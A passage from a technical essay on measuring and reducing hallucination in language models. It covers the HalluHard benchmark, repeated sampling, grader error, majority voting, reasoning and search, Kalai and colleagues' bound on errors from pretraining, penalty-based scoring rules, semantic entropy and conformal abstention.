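The 4.2% figure fits Gemini 4 Argon much better than Carbon. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, and Argon has the lowest published rate, 4%, and an accuracy of 48%. Most likely, someone attached Argon's figure to Carbon. Voss dates the data to 7 November, so a later run or a different reasoning setting could also explain the figure. The 11% figure is better sourced than the 4.2% because it comes from the company that ran the test and is reported with its setting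 and denominator.

### Long answers with citations

Most people ask chatbots open questions, get several paragraphs back, and ask more. HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two responses, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

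Outside programming, hallucination is measured claim by claim. A grading program splits the responses into individual claims, looks up the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. If the source fails either check, the claim counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the program could extract and verify.

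In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but its content contradicts the claim, because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

This test is stricter than checking whether a claim is true. If a model correctly gave 1904 as the year the Harrowmere library opened but cited a local history that doesn't exist, SimpleQA's grader would mark the date correct and HalluHard's would count a hallucination. Fan and colleagues chose this approach because, like Bang and colleagues, they define hallucination as a lack of grounding, not as falsehood. They can't inspect the training data, so they ask the model for a source. A model that reproduces a fact from its training data but cites the wrong source therefore scores badly.

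For programming questions, the hallucination rate is a share of responses rather than of claims. The grader checks for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist, and a single one makes the whole response count as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues' published average for each model combines three shares of claims with this share of responses, so it isn't the probability that a given claim or response is wrong.

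The table shows results for two models, each tested with and without web search. The first three rows give percentages of claims, and the fourth gives percentages of responses.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
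| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Web search lowered average hallucination rates by about 16 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and by half for Claude Opus 4.5. Some online summaries say that it raised certain models' rates, but rates rose in only two of the eight comparisons within a subject, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance. Each is only a little over one standard error, given samples of at most 1,500 claims per model for legal cases and 600 responses for programming.

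Search helped much more with finding real sources than with describing them. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support the claim 51.6% of the time, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they had to describe papers they had not read in full.

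On the questions that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response came up again later. A test with single questions can't detect this. In programming, rates fell as the conversation went on, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure but real and others invented. Models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the real ones. Benchmarks that ask about invented things, as part of HalluLens does, may therefore make models look more cautious than they are about obscure facts.

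The models in the table are now at least a generation old, so these figures describe the state of models in early 2026. Search may still fix references more readily than content in newer models, but these scores don't show that it does.

### Asking the same question again

Most benchmarks ask each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by running a sample of models ten times and finding that the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. They must mean 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is half a point on the published scale, because a single changed answer among 6,000 would move the published score by at least 0.017.

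A model's total score can stay about the same from run to run while its answers to individual questions change. For example, two models might each score about 50% on 1,000 questions. The first always gets the same 500 right, while the second has an even chance of being right on every question each time it is asked. One run of the benchmark wouldn't show this difference. Over five runs, the first model is right every time on 500 questions, and the second on only about 31. But the second is right at least once on about 969 questions, compared with 500 for the first.

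Accuracy from a single run doesn't distinguish questions the model gets right on some runs from questions it gets wrong in the same way every time, but the difference matters for what a system should return. If the model is sometimes right, several samples will usually contain a right answer, and a prediction set can include it. A set can't help when the model repeats the same error every time.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots that the public uses change their answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then scored by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were consistency, factuality, timeliness, transparency about sources and uncertainty, and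 what Full Fact calls civic responsibility, which includes balance.

Many answers were accurate throughout, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer. More often, a chatbot gave outdated information or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A benchmark made up of short answers that don't change over time would miss both faults.

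Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a hallucination rate. The daily schedule also doesn't separate randomness in the model from the effects of any updates to the chatbot or search results between days. To isolate the randomness, a tester would have to ask the same version many times on one day. Full Fact's method is closer to the experience of a user, who can't tell which of these affected the answer and usually asks only once.

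### When the grader is wrong

Every rate above depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes, sometimes because the reference answer is wrong. A model with 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA fails on 4.9% of the questions. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, those faults could account for more than half of its failures. At 50% accuracy, they could account for only about 6%.

The same arithmetic applies when a grader misses a paraphrase. Gemini 4 Argon's score on AA-Omniscience v1.1 works out to roughly 1,440 right answers and 62 wrong ones out of 3,000. If the grader marked 2% of the truly right answers as wrong, about 29 of those 62, nearly half, would be grading errors. At the same grader error rate, Claude Fable 5.1 would have about 42 grading errors among its roughly 660 wrong answers, or 6%. As models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of their measured hallucinations can come from the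 grader, so differences between very low rates are less reliable than differences between high ones.

Jackson and colleagues chose their first grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. A language model from one company could be biased when grading competitors' models. Artificial Analysis uses three models from three companies in a different benchmark, where judges compare the quality of long pieces of work, to reduce favouritism towards a judge's own model family. AA-Omniscience has only one grader, which is easier to defend when the grader has a short reference answer to compare with, because grading then requires less subjective judgement.

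Long answers are harder to grade than short ones. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The students agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on whether a reference was correct and 92.5% on whether it supported the claim. The automatic grader agreed with the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of the reference checks but only 87.9% of the content checks. SAFE, an older checking program that reads only search-engine snippets, agreed on 81.8% of the content checks. SAFE may reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deep in a document.

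The grader's error of around 12% in judging content is tolerable when rates range from 30% to 85%, and it is far too small to explain the fall in Claude Opus 4.5's average from 60.0% to 30.2%. But it is another reason to ignore gaps of two or three points. The check on the grader was also small and covered only one of the four subjects, so its accuracy on legal cases and medical guidelines is less certain.

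### Scoring a set

A prediction set needs two numbers. The first is coverage, which a tester estimates as the share of test questions whose set contains at least one admissible answer. The second is the average number of candidates in a set. If *C*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the set for question *j* and there are *n* questions, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{C(x_j)\text{ contains an admissible answer}\}, \qquad \text{size} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |C(x_j)|$$

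where the symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not. With 1,000 questions, a system whose true coverage is 90% will usually score between 88% and 92%. The size should count semantic clusters, not strings.

Coverage and average size also apply to single answers and abstentions. A single answer is a set of one, and an abstention is an empty set, which never contains the correct answer. Model A from the start of this section answers 945 of 1,000 questions, so its average size is 0.945, and its coverage is 54%. Model B has an average size of 0.761 and a coverage of 43%.

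Neither coverage nor set size is useful alone, because a model could score well on coverage by listing every year from 1800 to 2000, or on size by returning empty sets. A few very large sets can also make the average size misleading. If 90 sets have one member and ten have fifty, the average is 5.9, though no set is close to that size, so testers should also report how the sizes are distributed.

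The measures for single answers don't account for the size of a set. In the hypothetical test of 100 questions, 47 sets had more than one candidate. These were the 40 sets with the right answer and at least one wrong one, and seven of the 10 sets with only wrong answers. The other 53 sets, including the 50 with only the right answer, had one candidate each. If each of the 47 larger sets had two candidates, the average size across all 100 sets would be 1.47. If each had ten, the average would be 5.23, and the user would have far more checking to do.

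Coverage is 90% in both cases. A grader that accepts any set containing the right answer would mark 90 sets right and 10 wrong, for a net score of 80. A grader that rejects any set containing a wrong answer would mark 50 right and 50 wrong, for a net score of 0. Each grader gives the same score to the system that offers two candidates as to the one that offers ten.

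## The view that a model should always give its best single answer

Someone who asks when the Harrowmere library opened wants a year. A system that always gives its best single answer provides one that may be right, whereas an abstention cannot be. If the answer is easy to check, a wrong year does little harm.

Models that abstain do miss some questions they would have answered correctly. In a test reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When prompted to make its best guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right, a gain of about 250 questions. But it also got 76.7% wrong, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

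Guesses this poor are a weak argument for always answering. A better argument is that a system can improve its answer before the user sees it by sampling the model several times, letting it reason for longer, or giving it a search tool.

### Majority vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the standard way to turn many samples into one answer. The model works through the question several times, and the system ignores the working and returns the most common final answer:

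$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the final answer in sample *i*, and *m* is the number of samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reports an early result in which a vote over forty samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school arithmetic from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting works when the wrong answers vary enough that the right answer gets the most votes. If a model's wrong answers are all different, voting can return the right answer every time, even if the model is right only 30% of the time. In the Harrowmere example, the wrong answers don't vary enough. The year 1901 has nine votes and 1904 has six, so the vote returns 1901.

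More samples would make this worse. Suppose the shares in the Harrowmere table are the model's true probabilities. The chance of getting 1904 is then 30% with a single sample, about 20% with a vote over twenty samples, and about 4% with a vote over a hundred. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) explains that a vote estimates the model's most probable answer, and that the estimate improves with more samples. When that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return it.

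Voting can lower the chance of a right answer on most of the questions in a hard test. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting with each of two small models on 198 difficult science questions, and the chance fell on 56.6% of them for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because the chance rose a great deal on a few questions.

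Stronger models do better, but their majority votes also miss right answers that appear among the samples. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions, with sixteen samples per question from each model. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. So when the vote was wrong, the samples included a right answer in 43% of cases. The other 57% were sampling failures, where no sample was right and no way of choosing among them could have helped.

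Ma and Zhang also had the models write programs to compute the answer. When at least six of eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the vote, switching to it corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. This method only works for answers that a program can compute, which excludes facts such as the year a library opened.

On factual questions, voting among a model's sampled answers does little for accuracy. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested five models with up to fifteen samples per question. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gained about one percentage point, o3-mini gained nothing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained four points. Voting made wrong answers less common for every model, but mostly by replacing them with abstentions. Of the wrong answers that voting removed for GPT-5-mini on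 SimpleQA, 74% became abstentions. For Qwen3-8B the figure was 97%. A system that must always answer would lose most of this reduction in wrong answers.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues compared several models with this feature on and off. The table gives percentages of all the SimpleQA questions they asked; the models abstained on the rest.

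| Model | Right, reasoning off | Right, reasoning on | Wrong, reasoning off | Wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |

Reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy and cut its wrong answers by more than a third. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained less when they reasoned, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer wrong answers with reasoning, but only because it abstained more.

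These gains come from a modest amount of reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues made fourteen models reason for longer, most showed no consistent improvement. GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold. Most new errors came on questions where the model had previously abstained. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested, wrongly, that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then supported the date with invented details and ended up "fairly sure" of it.

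Reasoning helps even with a question like the Harrowmere one, which has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two causes. The first is extra computation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with the sentence "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second is that recalling related facts helps the model reach the right one. Giving the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the benefit. However, when the recalled facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too.

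*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise concludes that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. Reasoning cannot supply a date that the model never learned.

Reasoning also makes a model's errors rarer but harder to detect from disagreement between samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. With reasoning on, the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, but the remaining errors were more alike. The chance that two wrong answers matched rose in all ten comparisons, and for the smaller model on one mathematics test it rose from 38% to 51%. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model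 and test reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much a search tool can reduce false claims in long answers, in the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, browsing cut the share of false claims from 24.2% to 5.7% for the older model o3, and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. On two tests about concepts and objects, gpt-5-thinking's rates were below 1.5% without browsing and fell to 0.7% and 0.8% with it.

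Real conversations are harder. According to a third chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 11.6% for gpt-5-main, the faster model of the same generation, and 22.0% for o3.

Search seems to help most when a model remembers little. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% of questions right from memory, while Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4%. On a separate set of questions that allowed search, they scored 73.2% and 83.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 46 points to 11, as one would expect if search makes up for what a model doesn't remember. Because the two sets of questions differ, the rise in each model's score does not measure the effect of search.

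Newer models may gain less from search. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of information-seeking questions, turning on search raised GPT-5.4's factuality score only from 0.890 to 0.896 and lowered Claude 4.6's from 0.878 to 0.852. Gemini's score rose from 0.867 to 0.916. However, scores near 0.9 leave little room for improvement, and search cut average hallucination rates substantially on HalluHard, a much harder test.

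Search can also help a model check text for errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that search results helped five Qwen3 models find and correct factual errors, although the stronger models gained little and the benefit depended on the quality of the results.

Supporters of the single-answer view have good evidence that reasoning and search make answers more accurate. The main objection is about questions where the model lacks the relevant fact.

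### Why pretraining leads to false answers

Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. The training text follows a probability distribution *p*, which gives no probability to *E*, and the model has learned a distribution *p̂*. In the "is it valid?" problem, a classifier labels each statement valid or false. Half the statements are drawn from *p*, so they are valid, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from *E*.

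Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements, and false otherwise. Let err<sub>iiv</sub> be the share of statements it labels wrongly, and err the probability that a statement it generates is false. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

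- **err<sub>iiv</sub>** is large when no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with strangers' birthdays.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** is |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* is the set of statements that the model labels valid. It compares how often the model produces such statements with how often they occur in training text, so it is a weak measure of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, for the same reason that it leaves most base models well calibrated.

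The proof splits the statements at the threshold. The classifier wrongly accepts each false statement above it. Such a statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the classification test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

Let *B* be the set of all statements at or below the threshold. The classifier's mistakes in *B* are the valid statements it rejects. Valid statements make up half the test, so twice the weight of these mistakes is *p*(*B*). The model produces statements from *B* with probability at least *p*(*B*) − δ. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this probability can fall on valid statements, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *p*(*B*) − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must fall on false statements. Adding the bounds for the two regions gives the theorem.

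### Birthdays and facts seen once

When the model answers questions, the second term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of false ones. Ignoring 29 February, a birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.005.

Suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of a certain group of people, and the training text always answers such questions with a date. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date false. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about all the true ones, which makes err<sub>iiv</sub> one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 0.005, or about 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

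Real training text contains some people's birthdays and not others. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose there are a hundred statements about birthdays, of which eighty concern ten famous people and twenty concern twenty people mentioned once each. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 do not mention the person it concerns. So 20%, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, is also a good estimate of the chance that the next statement would concern someone new.

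The model has no information about these new people's birthdays. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore imagines choosing the dates only after training has finished, which changes nothing for the model. However it labels the dates, it will be wrong half the time on average. Twice this error is the whole share of new people, so a calibrated model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. In full, with probability at least 99%,

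$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of false answers to question *c*, and *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and sr at 20%, the bound is about 18% for a model with δ of zero. It is close to the best possible, because a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it sees and guesses evenly on the others has an error rate of at most about sr.

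The bound explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since training text repeats them constantly, but not why models invent references to books and articles, which also tend to appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may invent references because they are poorly suited to storing such facts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result does not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and return "I don't know" for everything else. The program would never hallucinate, but it would not be a calibrated model of ordinary text.

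The same applies to a language model that learns to abstain. If it outputs "I don't know" for every question about an unseen birthday, where the training text would have given a date, δ rises to 1 and the bound falls below zero, so the theorem rules nothing out. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that training after pretraining could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

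The theorem does not constrain a system that always returns the model's most likely answer either, because such a system puts all its probability on one date, which makes δ close to 1. This does not support the single-answer view. If a system knows nothing about someone's birthday and must name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, however its developers trained it. Further training can remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but only if the model is allowed not to answer.

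Developers have not yet trained models to stop guessing. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 stated answers confidently in "a surprising number of cases" when it was unsure. Anthropic also wrote that another model, Mythos 5.1, abstained less often than its predecessor when tested without search, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

### Looking up rare facts

A defender of single answers can reply that a model doesn't need to remember rare facts if it can look them up. A birthday that never appeared in the training text may still be in an online obituary, and the model needs only one reliable page to give the answer.

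This is a strong reply, because search gives the model information that voting and reasoning cannot. Zhao and colleagues prove that no procedure that only queries a fixed model can have more information about the right answer than the model already holds. In their experiments with GPT-5-mini on questions that require finding obscure documents, more computation without search left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions.

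But some questions have no answer that a search can find. Many people's birthdays are not public, and the only record of the Harrowmere library's opening might be a handwritten minute book in the town archive. A search might find nothing, or a web page that repeats the wrong year. A system that must always answer would still reply "1901", and the user could not tell this from a date it had found in the town's records.

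## The view that a model should answer only when confident

Many researchers think that a model should answer only when its answer is likely enough to be right, and otherwise say "I don't know". A model that is allowed to abstain doesn't have to make up facts it never learned, such as a person's birthday. The threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The policy requires tests that don't penalize abstaining and a way to estimate the chance that an answer is right.

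### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while an abstention scores none. Kalai and colleagues point out in an article on OpenAI's website that a model guessing birthdays will look better over thousands of questions than one that abstains.

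Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so an abstention may score below a hallucination.

Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a SimpleQA test in which the older o4-mini abstained on only 2.6% of questions and got 20.6% right. It ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, o4-mini got 20.2% right and GPT-5-mini scored higher, so GPT-5-mini had trailed only because it abstained.

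Search does not remove this incentive. If a search finds nothing useful, a right-or-wrong grader still rewards a guess.

### When an answer is worth the risk

An old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and so beats abstaining, exactly when

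$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If we treat the 45% share for 1901 as the true chance that it is right, the Harrowmere answer has these expected scores:

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for "1901" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.20 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −4.50 | Abstain |

The break-even penalty is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. With any larger penalty the model should abstain.

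The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. This appears to be a slip, because the formula printed just above, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives a penalty of 3 for a threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 2 for a threshold of two-thirds.

No single penalty suits every question, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more damage than a made-up expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess freely when mistakes carry no penalty and hold back when each one loses nine points. If the rule is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty, and developers can't tell which behaviour the test is meant to reward.

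An evaluator can ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check whether the model's answers are right often enough at each, without the model having to state a probability. The proposal's weakness is that chatbot users rarely say how sure they want the answer to be, so a model that follows a stated threshold well may still misjudge the stakes when no threshold is given.

### The experiment with stated rules

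*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested whether a stated rule changes which version of a system scores best. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model writes two independent responses and judges whether they are consistent. The system returns the first response if they are and abstains otherwise.

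The question included the scoring rule in only half of the comparison, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Abstaining makes no sense at a threshold of zero, so there the model picked the better of its two responses instead.

Each cell below gives the average score per question without the consistency check, then with it. The score is accuracy when the penalty is 0, and the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly when the penalty is 1.

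| Model | Rule not stated, *L* = 0 | Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

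When no rule was stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. It also cut the share of wrong answers (the first column of scores minus the second) from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy.

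Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still answered far too often at higher penalties. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although it had been told to answer only when more than 75% confident.

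The experiment used one benchmark and default settings. It shows only which version of a system would do better under a given score, not whether developers would train different models if leaderboards changed. Google's models abstained more after Artificial Analysis began ranking by net score, which suggests that developers might, though Google may have had other reasons.

### Measuring confidence by disagreement

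A threshold is no use without an estimate of *p*. The best-known method for free-form answers is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues compute from the semantic clusters in a candidate pool:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of samples in cluster *c*. For the Harrowmere question, the shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.359 + 0.361 + 0.285 + 0.230 = 1.235. The entropy would be 0 if all twenty samples gave the same year, and ln 20, or about 3.0, if they gave twenty different years. A system abstains when the entropy is above some limit.

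Farquhar and colleagues measured how well entropy identifies wrong answers using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy computed on the strings, without grouping them by meaning, averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. The models were from the Llama 2 generation, now several years old, and the researchers noticed that asking the model seemed to work better as model size increased.

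Entropy measures the spread of all the sampled answers, but the threshold rule needs a measure of confidence in the one answer the system would give. Suppose twenty samples split evenly between two years, so the entropy is 0.69. If instead fourteen samples agree on one year and the other six each give a different one, the entropy rises to 1.15, even though the leading answer's share rises from 50% to 70%. A system that ranks questions by entropy would therefore choose to answer the evenly split question before the one with a clear majority. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) also doubt that entropy is suitable for deciding whether to release a particular answer, and instead count how many other samples agree with it.

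### Errors repeated on every run

Neither measure can detect an error that all the samples share. If all twenty samples gave 1911, the system would return the wrong year with its highest possible confidence.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where fifteen samples and the model's most likely answer all have the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores below 0.5 are expected here, since a self-consistent error has an entropy of zero and no right answer can have less.

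Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer varying errors than small models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models date from 2024, but Althoubi's 2026 finding that reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike suggests that the problem has not gone away.

A second model can help detect errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict errors from a model's internal activations. Probes on the answering model alone scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same dataset. Adding a probe on a second model given the same answer raised the range to 0.81 to 0.93. The method needs graded examples for training and access to both models' activations,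 which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

### Abstention with a guarantee

An entropy of 1.235 or a share of 45% does not say how often such answers are wrong. Conformal abstention uses calibration data to turn a confidence score into a limit on wrong answers. In the version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the system samples several responses, takes the one that matches the most others, and abstains if the number of matches is below a threshold λ. To set λ, the designer runs the system on *n* calibration questions and counts *w*(λ), the number it would answer wrongly at each threshold. The designer then picks the lowest λ for which

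$$\frac{w(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the share of questions on which the user tolerates a wrong answer. The system's chance of answering a new question wrongly is then at most α.

To see why, imagine someone who knows the answers to all *n* + 1 questions, including the new one, and picks the lowest threshold that gives at most α(*n* + 1) wrong answers. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so the chance of answering it wrongly is at most α. The designer's threshold is never lower than this one, because the added 1 counts the new question as a wrong answer. A higher threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the chance of a wrong answer is still at most α.

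Suppose a designer has 199 calibration questions, draws twenty samples for each and sets α at 10%. The counts below are invented.

| Matches required | Answered | Wrong | (*w* + 1)/200 | Wrong, of answered | 95% upper bound on wrong, of answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 140 | 40 | 20.5% | 28.6% | 36% |
| 12 | 110 | 19 | 10.0% | 17.3% | 24% |
| 15 | 90 | 9 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 17% |
| 18 | 65 | 2 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 9.4% |

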